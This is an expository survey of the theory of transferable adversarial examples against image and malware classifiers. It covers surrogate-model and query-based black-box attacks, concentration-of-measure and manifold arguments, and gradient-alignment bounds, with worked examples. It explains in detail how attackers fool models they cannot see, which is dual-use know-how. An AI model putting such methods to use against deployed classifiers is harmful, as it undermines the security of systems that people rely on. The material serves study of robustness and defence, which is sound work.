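# Transferable adversarial attacks in theory: when one attack fools many classifiers, and how many queries an attacker needs

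## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs changed too slightly for a person to notice, which an image classifier mislabels even though it labeled the originals correctly. An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a second model, one that its maker did not use to build it and may never have had access to. Transfer is a security problem because keeping a model secret does not fully protect it. An attacker who cannot see inside a company's model can train a similar one, build an adversarial example that fools it, and submit that example to the company's model. Researchers have known since 2013 that this often works, and theorists have since tried to establish when it must work, when it cannot, and how many queries the attacker needs.

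### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. The theory assumes that each input has a correct label h(x), the ground truth, and that natural inputs are drawn at random from some probability distribution. The error set of f is the set of inputs where f(x) differs from h(x). The risk of f is its error rate, the probability that a natural input falls in the error set.

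A perturbation is whatever the attacker adds to x. The attacker must keep its size, measured by a norm, within a budget ε. Under the max norm, the size is the largest change to any coordinate, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 0.1. The ℓ2 norm measures straight-line distance. Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker with budget ε can move a natural input into the error set.

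Suppose the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "positive" from 0.50 upward. A trained classifier uses a threshold of 0.52 instead. Its error set is the interval from 0.50 to 0.52, so its risk is 2%. If an attacker can shift any input by up to 0.05, they can move every input between 0.45 and 0.57 into the error set, so the adversarial risk is 12%.

Classifiers are much harder to defend when their inputs are images, because images have so many coordinates. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. If the weights have average magnitude m and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, the total moves by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average magnitude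 of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the total moves by 3.92, though no pixel moves by more than 0.1. For the same ε and m, the total moves further in a larger image.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of adversarial risk in the literature. The error-set definition compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with the true label of that input. The second compares it with the true label of the original, and the third with the classifier's answer on the original. In the example with the threshold at 0.52, the error-set definition gives a risk of 12% and the other two give 10%. The difference comes from inputs such as 0.46. Shifting it to 0.51 changes the true label to positive, but the classifier still answers "negative", and only the error-set definition counts this mistake. All three give the same risk if the classifier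 is right on the originals and the perturbation is too small to change the true label, which is a fair assumption for photographs. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-set definition for general use because it is the only one that guarantees the altered input is misclassified.

### What the attacker knows

In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) lists this as access to the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel slightly so that the error grows fastest, and alter the image accordingly.

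In the purest form of transfer attack, the attacker has no contact with the target model before the attack. The attacker can only collect similar data, train a surrogate model on it, craft adversarial examples against the surrogate and hope they also fool the target. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting "NoBox" and describes the attacker's knowledge as a set of classifiers known to include the target. The set may contain only the target, which means the attacker knows it exactly, or it may contain every network of some broad design.

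Between these extremes, the attacker may query the target. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) measures the attacker's access by the number of queries. With unlimited queries, an attacker learns the function exactly and so in effect has white-box access. The paper defines query complexity as, roughly, the smallest number of queries with which some attacker does about as well as one with full access. An attacker can also combine queries with a surrogate, by training the surrogate on inputs sent to the target and the answers received.

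Some services answer a query with a score for every class, while others return only the predicted class, in which case the query is called a hard-label query. In *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) rank one kind of access above another if an attacker can use it to compute what the other provides. For example, an attacker with the parameters can compute the scores and then read off the label. The ordering is only partial, because an attacker who has the training data but cannot query the model ranks neither above nor below one who has no data and a thousand hard-label queries. In their survey of published attacks, they found that knowledge of the training data or the training process could make up for most of what an attacker loses by not seeing the model.

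A "black-box" attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters, but researchers disagree about whether the attacker can query it. Demontis and colleagues use the term for an attacker who may not query at all, while Głuch and Urbanke use it for one who learns by querying. A success rate for "black-box attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning is intended.

### The first observations

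In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues were the first to report transfer in deep networks. For each image, they searched for a very small change that would make a given network wrong, then tested the altered images on other networks. To see whether such changes depended on the details of a network's training, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. The altered test digits fooled the network they were made for every time, and fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength caused errors 2.4% of the time.

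Stretching the same perturbations made this weak effect strong. When the average distortion per pixel rose from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise. A change just large enough to carry an image across the first network's boundary usually fails on the second network, but a somewhat larger change in the same direction often succeeds.

Their figures also show why a transfer rate needs a note on what it counts. One of their linear classifiers, deliberately constrained in training, misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training digits and 21.1% of the digits altered to fool a small neural network. The attack did not increase this classifier's error rate, so reporting the 21.1% as a transfer rate without that context would be misleading.

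A year later Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs much less computation. It shifts every pixel by ε in one step, according to the sign of the gradient. They also found that different models tend to give the same wrong answer. Among digits altered to fool a maxout network (a type of deep network), they looked only at those that both it and a simple softmax classifier got wrong. The two gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, whereas picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. A third model, built from units that respond only near particular points, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the agreement to different models learning similar, nearly linear functions, though they acknowledged that this does not explain every shared mistake.

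Two papers from 2016 showed that attackers could exploit transfer. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who can make hard-label queries and has no large training set. They sent synthetic inputs to a network hosted by the company MetaMind, trained a surrogate on the returned labels, and crafted adversarial examples on the surrogate. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of them. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, then found that transfer was not limited to neural networks. Of the digits they altered to fool a logistic regression, a support vector machine misclassified 91.43% and a decision tree 87.42%. Transfer rates varied widely, though, and their deep neural network was the hardest target, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples crafted on other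 kinds of model.

### Learning from samples

To reason about all the models an attacker might face, theorists use ideas from learning theory. A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a learner can choose from, such as all thresholds on a line or all networks of one architecture. In PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, the learner receives labelled examples drawn independently from the natural distribution. It must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose risk is at most α. The number of examples it needs depends on the flexibility of the class, usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds with "positive" on the right, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold can label the left of two points positive and the right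 one negative. For straight lines in the plane it is 3. When the class has VC dimension d and contains a perfect classifier, the learner needs about (d + log(1/δ))/α examples, up to a constant factor. Hanneke settled that long-open question in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). With d = 10, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 1,300 examples.

The PAC guarantee covers only natural inputs. A learner allowed 2% risk can return a threshold of either 0.48 or 0.52 and still meet the guarantee. Transfer depends on where the error set lies, but PAC learning bounds only its size.

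### Three claims that sound alike

Work on transfer contains three different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools one model on most inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed one pattern per network and added it to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For two of the six networks, it changed the predicted label of more than 90% of the photographs. These results are for the network each pattern was computed for, so they don't measure transfer to a second model.

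An adversarial example transfers, in the ordinary sense, when it is crafted on one model and also fools another. Some universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images, also transfer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this separately. The pattern they computed for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels in each of the other five networks. The pattern for GoogLeNet changed 78.9% of labels in GoogLeNet itself and between 39% and 46% in the others. So a perturbation that works across images won't necessarily work equally well across models.

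The strongest claim about transfer is that one procedure can fool every model in a class. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) describes such a procedure as the dual of a universal perturbation. A universal perturbation uses one change against all inputs, while this procedure uses one distribution of inputs against all models. The paper's formal version, the Transferable Attack, must produce inputs that make every defender of bounded size err and that look natural to all of them.

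The thresholds from before show how much the second and third claims differ. A classifier with threshold 0.52 errs between 0.50 and 0.52, and one with threshold 0.51 errs between 0.50 and 0.51, so an input moved to 0.505 fools both, while one moved to 0.515 fools only the first. A classifier with threshold 0.48 errs between 0.48 and 0.50, so no input fools both it and the 0.52 classifier. But an attacker who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 fools each of these two with probability 1/2. This is why the strongest claim is about procedures, which may be random, and why proving that every model has *some* attack does not prove that one attack works on every model.

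Two classifiers can be equally accurate and equally fragile without sharing any adversarial examples. The classifiers with thresholds 0.48 and 0.52 show this, since each has 2% risk and 12% adversarial risk, but no adversarial example fools both. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) examined the hypothesis that low error together with low robustness implies transfer. They rejected it as a general rule, using a task made from altered digits that is less artificial than the threshold example.

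### Whether the input must lie near a natural one

So far, the attacker has started from a natural input and changed it only within a budget. Much of the theory uses this setup, including the work of Bose and colleagues and of Głuch and Urbanke. Głuch and colleagues remove both restrictions and let the attacker submit any input.

Without a distance limit, the attacker needs some other restriction, or the problem becomes trivial. If natural inputs in the toy example fall only between 0 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 1, the classifier with threshold 0.52 has no risk. It also has no adversarial risk with a budget of 0.05, because no natural input lies near its error set. An attacker free to send any number can send 0.51, which the classifier mislabels. But a defender could easily flag that input, because it is far from every natural one. Gluch and colleagues therefore require that no defender within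 the size bound can tell the attacker's inputs from natural ones. An input may then be any distance from the natural examples, as long as no defender with that limited computing power can detect it.

Whether it is more realistic to limit the size of the perturbation or to allow arbitrary inputs depends on the attack. A distance budget suits a photograph that must still look the same to a person. It suits a malicious instruction planted in a web page much less well, because the attacker can write any text that seems ordinary enough. Results from one setting may not hold in the other. With bounded perturbations and unlimited computing power, detecting adversarial examples is known to be as hard as classifying them correctly. Gluch and colleagues point out that the argument for this does not apply to their model, where inputs are arbitrary and every party has limited computing power.

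## How the shape of the data makes accurate classifiers share adversarial examples

Low error alone does not guarantee that adversarial examples transfer, so a proof of transfer must also assume something about the data, the classifiers or both. Most of these proofs show only that some perturbation changes the answers of both models, and an attacker who can see only one model might never find it.

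### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that natural images come from a generator g. The generator turns a latent vector z, a list of d random numbers drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, into an image g(z). Many image-generating networks work this way.

The generator must also be smooth, meaning that nearby latent vectors give similar images. Let w(ε) be the distance within which two latent vectors always give images that differ by at most ε. The function w is the inverse of the generator's modulus of continuity. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, then w(ε) = ε/L.

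Now take two classifiers, f and h, that disagree on at most a fraction δ of natural images. If each has a risk of at most 1%, for example, they disagree on at most 2%. The theorem gives a lower bound on the share of natural images that have a perturbation of size at most ε changing the answers of both classifiers:

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−w(ε)²/2) − 2δ

The proof relies on concentration of measure. In a high-dimensional normal distribution, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that holds half of it. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set has probability 1/2, then at least 99.87% of latent vectors lie within distance 3 of it, regardless of its shape or the number of dimensions.

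To apply this to one class, say "cat", let A be the set of latent vectors whose images both classifiers label something other than "cat". The theorem assumes that the share of images f puts in any class, plus δ, is at most 1/2, so A has probability at least 1/2 and nearly every latent vector lies within w(ε) of A. If both classifiers label g(z) "cat" and z′ is a vector in A within that distance of z, then the perturbation g(z′) − g(z) has size at most ε. Adding it to g(z) produces g(z′), which neither classifier labels "cat". Summing over all classes gives the first two terms of the bound. The 2δ term accounts for images on which f and h disagree before any perturbation.

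With w(ε) = 3 and δ = 0.02, the exponential term is 1.253 × 0.0111, or about 0.014, and 2δ is 0.04. The bound is therefore about 0.95, so at least about 95% of natural images have a perturbation that changes both classifiers' answers.

A typical latent vector has length about √d, so the distance of 3 is relatively smaller when d is larger. If the generator roughly preserves lengths, the perturbation is about 30% of the image's size when d is 100 and about 3% when d is 10,000.

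The theorem has two limits that matter for transfer. The proof picks z′ using both classifiers, so it shows that a common perturbation exists, not that an attack crafted on f will fool h. The theorem also counts any change of answer, even when the new answer is correct. The generator can produce the perturbed image g(z′), which may really belong to another class. If h is the ground truth, the theorem implies that for most images a single perturbation changes both f's answer and the correct label. Likewise, with thresholds of 0.48 and 0.52, moving an input from 0.475 to 0.525 changes both classifiers' answers, and both are right before and after. Fawzi and colleagues accept that small perturbations would fool humans too if images came from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space. They conclude that, if human vision is robust, natural images do not come from such a generator.

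### Whether photographs are concentrated enough

Fawzi and colleagues tested the single-classifier version of their bound by training a generator with 100 latent numbers on two image collections. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the bound implies that a quarter of images change class under some perturbation no larger than 36% of the typical image norm. The measured figure for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, was 1.1%. On CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), the bound was 10% and the measured figure for a wide residual network was 0.02%, so this network is about 500 times more fragile than the bound requires. These results are consistent with the theorem, which only sets an upper limit on robustness, but they show that it leaves most of the fragility unexplained.

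The smoothness assumption is also a problem. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that the theorem needs images of different classes to sit close together in the latent space. If cats and trucks form separate clusters, with no images in between, a smooth generator cannot turn one into the other with a small change. The paper therefore uses a separate generator for each class and counts only real errors. In this version the isoperimetric inequality expands the error set, so the conclusion depends on how often the classifier is already wrong. If the budget equals the generator's stretching factor L, no classifier with at least 5% risk can keep more than 75% accuracy under attack.

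Applying their argument to the errors that two classifiers share can give a result about transfer. Suppose both are wrong on the same 1% of a class. Then about 75% of that class lies within latent distance 3 of a shared error, and a budget of 3L is enough to reach it. If the two classifiers share no errors, the inequality implies nothing about transfer. This version is more useful than the original theorem for anyone who counts only real mistakes, but it doesn't explain why two models would make the same mistakes.

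Direct measurements of concentration are also evidence against it as a main explanation. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate it from samples of images and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) produced tighter estimates, which supported the stronger conclusion that concentration is not the main cause on the image benchmarks tested.

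The puzzle grows with image resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes to vary the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. As the number of pixels grew, each class occupied an exponentially shrinking share of the space of possible images. Theorems based on concentration usually assume instead that each class is spread out. When classes are tightly packed, a robust classifier is possible in principle. Yet adversarial examples became easier to build at higher resolution on every kind of network tested. The paper leaves open whether the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

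### Shifting inputs toward the other class

Tramèr and colleagues consider tasks with two classes, without needing a generator. Their attacker knows only the average input of each class, and moves every input a distance ε in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other. The attack doesn't use a model, so if it fools two models, they share adversarial examples.

For a linear classifier, let Δ be the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the two class averages. If Δ is positive and large compared with the error rate, shifting an input by about half the distance between the averages is enough, on average, to change the classifier's answer.

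An example with two Gaussian classes shows why accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. Suppose the inputs have 784 coordinates, each with random noise of standard deviation 1, and the class averages are 4 apart. Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between a linear classifier's weight vector and the line joining the class averages. The best linear classifier has Δ = 1 and errs on 2.3% of inputs. A classifier with Δ = 0.8 whose boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages errs on 5.5%, and any linear classifier with a lower error must have a larger Δ. Shifting every input by 2 along that line, toward the other class, raises the error of both classifiers to exactly 50%. A shift of 3 raises it to 84% for the first and 79% for the second, so at least 63% of the shifted inputs fool both. This shift is small compared with the length of a typical input, which is 28.

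In this example, however, a shift of 4 gives inputs from the positive class exactly the distribution of natural inputs from the negative class. Every accurate classifier, linear or not, therefore correctly changes its prediction. The shift counts as an attack only if the true label stays the same, which depends on the data.

Networks and other non-linear models need a further condition. One can view such a model as a feature map φ, which is everything the network computes before its last layer, followed by a linear classifier. Shifting the input moves its features, and Tramèr and colleagues split that movement into a part along the line between the class averages in feature space and a part at right angles to it. The sizes of the two parts, a and b, are measured in units of half the distance between those averages, and a is positive when its part points toward the other class. Their theorem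 shows that the shift fools the model on some inputs if the average of a is at least 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) times the average of b, but it does not establish how many.

The published factor is too small. The proof assumes that the part at right angles can align with the weights by at most 1 − Δ, but Pythagoras' theorem gives a limit of √(1 − Δ²). For a model with Δ = 0.51, the correct factor is 1.69 instead of 0.96, so the condition is harder to meet. The error doesn't affect linear models, because their b is zero.

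The attack works reasonably well on real digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained four kinds of model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, then shifted the test images by an ℓ2 distance of 4. The digits stayed readable, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit, so the models' wrong answers are real mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy on original digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Δ | Met the published condition |
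|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

With the corrected factor, it is no longer certain that the quadratic model and the fully connected network meet the condition, although the attack plainly worked on both. The convolutional network, the closest of the four to the models people use for photographs, did not meet even the weaker condition, and the attack worked least well on it. The same approach worked on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features cut a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a network's to 72%. The shift is small when the class averages lie close together, and it is effective when the feature map preserves the direction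 between them. The class averages are close in many image tasks, but a deep network does not necessarily preserve that direction.

### Digits on which attacks do not transfer

The same paper contains a counterexample. Tramèr and colleagues first trained a linear and a quadratic model on the 3s and 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples crafted on one fooled the other more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels at the center of every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

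The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can multiply pixels, so it learned to use this product. A linear model can only add weighted pixels, and if each of the two is positive as often as it is negative, neither pixel alone carries information about the digit. The linear model therefore kept relying on the digit's shape.

Both models were still vulnerable, but to different attacks. Standard gradient attacks fooled only the linear model, while changing the two central pixels so that their product switched sign fooled only the quadratic one. The attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. So a shared adversarial example existed, as in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, but an attacker with only one of the models would not have found it.

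The altered digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. On ordinary MNIST, they found that the boundaries of different models lie close together. In one comparison between two networks, an adversarial perturbation needed an average length of 1.64 to cross the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 away from the first in that direction, so an attacker who overshoots a little will usually cross both.

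### Linear classifiers that separate the same data

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) drops the assumptions about averages and assumes only that linear classifiers label a common training set correctly. Among these, the maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is farthest from the nearest training point, and that distance is its margin. The paper shows that its weight vector w\* gives a direction that fools every linear classifier that labels the training set correctly, at every training point, provided the attacker moves far enough.

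The vector w\* is a weighted sum of the training points, Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label (+1 or −1), no αᵢ is negative, and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. If another classifier with weights w and offset b labels every training point correctly, then yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive for every i. Because Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, the terms in b cancel and w·w\* equals Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), which is positive. So moving a positive point against w\*, or a negative point along it, steadily pushes the other classifier's score toward the wrong side.

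A two-point training set shows how this differs from an ordinary transfer attack. The positive point is at (0, 1) and the negative point is at (0, −1). One classifier scores an input (s, t) as 0.995s + 0.1t, the other scores it as −0.995s + 0.1t, and both label it positive when the score is above zero. Both classify the two points correctly, but their boundaries are only 0.1 away from the points. The shortest attack on the first classifier moves the positive point about 0.1 to the left. This roughly doubles the second classifier's score, making it *more* confident in the right answer. To fool both, the attacker must move the point down by more than 1, ten times as far. The maximum-margin classifier for these two points has a margin of 1.

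Charles and colleagues prove that, for each separating classifier, a shift just longer than the maximum margin is enough to change its answer at the training point nearest its boundary. They also say that one fixed distance works for every separating classifier at every training point, which does not follow and is false in general. A third point, also positive, at (5, 1) gives a counterexample. The maximum margin is still 1, and the first classifier still gets every point right, but changing its answer at the new point takes a downward shift of more than 50. The required distance grows with the ratio of a point's distance from the boundary to the nearest point's distance.

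In practice, two models rarely have the same training data, and they make some training errors. Charles and colleagues also cover this case. They draw two training sets of n examples from the same distribution and assume that each linear classifier is right, by a clear margin, on all but a fraction ρ of its own set. Let K be the length of the longest input divided by that margin. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is adversarial for both classifiers on at least (1 − 2ρ)n − 2K√n − 4√(n ln n) examples from each set. With 60,000 examples, ρ = 5% and K = 20, that is about 41,000 examples, or 68% of each set. With 1,000 examples and the same ρ and K, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

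### From straight boundaries to ReLU networks

Charles and colleagues extend their result to two-layer ReLU networks with no negative weights in the second layer. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. The restriction on the weights makes the set of inputs labelled "negative" convex, which means it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

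The rest of the argument relies almost entirely on convexity. An attacker can use the direction from any negative training example to any positive one. If a network labels both correctly, at least one of the flat walls enclosing the negative region lies between them. Moving in that direction from any other point in the region eventually crosses the same wall. The direction depends only on the two examples, so it works for every network of this kind that fits the data. It also works for linear classifiers, because a half-space is convex.

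Conversely, the maximum-margin direction need not fool such a network. For example, with positive examples at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and a negative one at (0, −1), the maximum-margin direction points straight up. A network that labels a point positive exactly when its first coordinate is more than 0.5 from zero classifies all three correctly, and moving the negative example upward never changes the network's output. (The network that Charles and colleagues print to show this misclassifies two of its three training examples, but the claim is sound.) Their MNIST experiments are consistent with the claim. Examples crafted on linear classifiers fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random noise did, while examples crafted on networks fooled linear classifiers noticeably more often than noise did.

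We can conclude little about image networks from these results. The result for ReLU networks covers only one of the two classes and doesn't limit how far an input can be moved, so an "adversarial" change may take an image most of the way to a picture of something else. Ordinary networks also have negative weights in their later layers, so the region for either class need not be convex.

### Stepping off the data manifold

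In all the arguments so far, the guaranteed perturbation moves an input toward another class. Measured attacks suggest that the smallest perturbations also move the input out of the set of natural images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Fawzi and colleagues, changing the wide residual network's prediction took a perturbation of 0.59% of the image norm when the result had to be an image the generator could produce, but only 0.02% when it could be any image.

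In *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Chen and Liu (2023) assume that natural data lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. They also assume that different classes occupy parts of the manifold at least 2λ apart and that the attacker's budget ε is smaller than λ, so no perturbation can move an input to another class.

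Each classifier in the model is a product of two functions. The first, the semantic classifier, is positive for inputs closer to the region it has learned for one class and negative for inputs closer to the other. The second, the concentration multiplier, measures how natural the input looks. In the main case it equals (r − D)/(r + D), where D is the input's distance from the manifold and r is a fixed radius. With r = 0.1, the multiplier is 1 on the manifold, 0 at a distance of 0.1 and −1/3 at a distance of 0.2. A negative multiplier reverses the product's sign, so the classifier gives the wrong answer.

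The transfer theorem follows almost immediately. Suppose the surrogate and the target have the same multiplier and the original input lies in a region that the surrogate has learned. The budget is too small to change the sign of either semantic classifier, so an adversarial example can only fool the surrogate by making the shared multiplier negative, which changes the target's answer too. The surrogate doesn't have to classify the input correctly, because the argument doesn't depend on the labels in its semantic classifier. Chen and Liu use this to explain why Papernot and colleagues could attack with inaccurate surrogates.

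The shared multiplier is the weak point, because assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion. If the surrogate's radius is 0.1 and the target's is 0.2, an example 0.15 from the manifold fools only the surrogate, while one at 0.25 fools both. This at least fits Szegedy and colleagues' early observation that stretching a perturbation makes it transfer much better. Chen and Liu also construct a case in which transfer fails. Each model's multiplier there depends on the regions that model has learned, so the surrogate errs in regions it hasn't learned, which an accurate target classifies correctly.

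Curvature matters because an attacker has to get far enough from the manifold, and folds can prevent that. Stepping 0.15 straight off a flat manifold leaves the input 0.15 away, but if the manifold is folded into many layers 0.2 apart, no point between two layers is more than 0.1 from the nearest one. A model with r = 0.05 still has adversarial examples in the gaps, but one with r = 0.15 has none there. Chen and Liu measure the folding by the tubular radius, the distance one can step straight off the manifold from any point before getting closer to some other part of it. In the folded example it is about 0.1. They prove that if r is smaller than the tubular radius, every natural input has an adversarial example off the manifold. The proof also requires r to be smaller than the attacker's budget, a condition the theorem does not state. They suggest that folds help explain why transfer attacks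 succeed less often than attacks that query the target.

It is hard to say whether real networks look like this. Chen and Liu show that ReLU networks can approximate any classifier in their model, but the number of parameters in their construction grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and the attack is only guaranteed to make the network less confident, not to make it answer wrongly. In their only experiment, the data lay on a flat plane in three dimensions, and a small network's score fell as points moved farther above the plane. This supports the idea that confidence drops away from the data, but not that two image networks lose confidence in the same places.

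More recent work on images suggests that models do not all share one multiplier. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, 2026) argues that the boundaries of different models agree near the manifold and diverge away from it, so an attack that drifts off the manifold fits only the surrogate. Pulling attacks back toward the manifold as they ran improved the transfer of ten existing methods, which there would be little reason to expect if all models shared one multiplier. Weakness off the manifold is also avoidable. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can first replace each input with the nearest image the generator can produce. Fooling it with an arbitrary perturbation then takes at least half the distance needed with a natural-looking one.

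*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports an experiment that separates the effect of a shared input space from the effect of accuracy. The researchers trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and attacked them in two ways. Perturbations of the pixels, which all the networks received as input, transferred from one network to another. Each network had learned its own internal representation of the pixels, and perturbations of these internal activations harmed the network they were made for but showed little or no sign of transferring.

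## Gradient alignment and the bounds on transfer between two models

Most of the geometric theorems do not quantify how much a perturbation computed on the surrogate alone would harm the target. Demontis and colleagues derived a simple estimate of this harm.

### One step along the surrogate's gradient

Let ℓ(x) be the target's loss on input x, which grows as the answer gets worse, and let g be its gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ, or a nearly linear loss, ℓ(x + δ) is about ℓ(x) + δ·g. The attacker cannot see g, so they take a step of ℓ2 length ε along the surrogate's gradient instead. The target's loss then rises by about

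ε × (length of g) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out.

With ε = 0.5, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.2, the loss rises by 0.2. An attacker with access to the target can follow its gradient exactly, for a cosine of 1 and a rise of 1.0. An attacker using the surrogate needs a step five times as long to match that, assuming the loss stays linear that far. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues' stretched perturbations transferred much better. Even so, a cosine of 0.2 is well above what a random direction would give. In 784 dimensions, a random direction's cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.036 in magnitude, and the direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

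An attack can raise the loss without causing a wrong answer. Demontis and colleagues use a loss that subtracts directly from the classifier's score for the correct label. In the example, the transfer attack therefore fools the target only on inputs with a score below 0.2, while the white-box attack works on inputs with scores up to 1.0.

Under the max norm, the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, as in the fast gradient sign method, so transfer depends on how much the two gradients agree in sign. If they agree on pixels that carry 60% of the target's total gradient magnitude and have opposite signs on the rest, the attack achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the rise in loss that a white-box attack would produce.

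### What the experiments found

Demontis and colleagues measured both factors in the formula, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment (the cosine). They also measured the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given input changes when the surrogate is retrained on a fresh sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, an attack may exploit a quirk of one training run.

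They trained several kinds of classifier to tell 8s from 9s in MNIST, using 5,900 digits for the targets and a different 5,900 for the surrogates. They trained each kind twice, once with strong regularization (a penalty on complexity) and once with weak.

- **Gradient size.** For each kind of model they could attack directly, the strongly regularized version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. The comparison does not work across kinds. The weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable.
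- **Alignment.** Where the cosine was higher, the transfer attack came closer to the error rate of the white-box attack. An attacker cannot compute this cosine without access to the target, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for planning an attack.
- **Variability.** Strongly regularized surrogates had more stable losses and produced attacks that transferred better. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

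The main findings also held on the DREBIN malware data.

The formula does not account for two results from Demontis and colleagues. Random forests have no useful gradient, because their output changes in jumps, yet attacks crafted on other models fooled them on the digits. One tree checked whether a pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The formula also implies that a transfer attack cannot beat a white-box one, since a cosine cannot exceed 1. But in experiments where the attacker corrupted the training data instead of the test inputs, attacks built on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than white-box attacks. They attribute this to smoother surrogates, on which the search for a good attack is less likely to get stuck.

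### An upper bound on transfer

The first-order estimate ignores how the gradient changes over the perturbation. *TRS* (2021) accounts for this by assuming that both models are β-smooth, meaning the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of distance. The estimate is then off by at most βε²/2.

The paper's bounds concern targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. An attack transfers if both models classify the original input correctly and both give the attacker's label afterwards. For a surrogate F and a target G, the probability of this is at most

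(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²)

provided that the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on natural inputs, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any unaltered input. B is a limit on the length of both models' gradients, and S_max is the largest cosine between them at any input and for any label.

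Take average losses of 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, ε = 0.5 and B = 2.

| Smoothness β | Largest cosine | Bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 0 | 34% |
| 6 | 0 | None |

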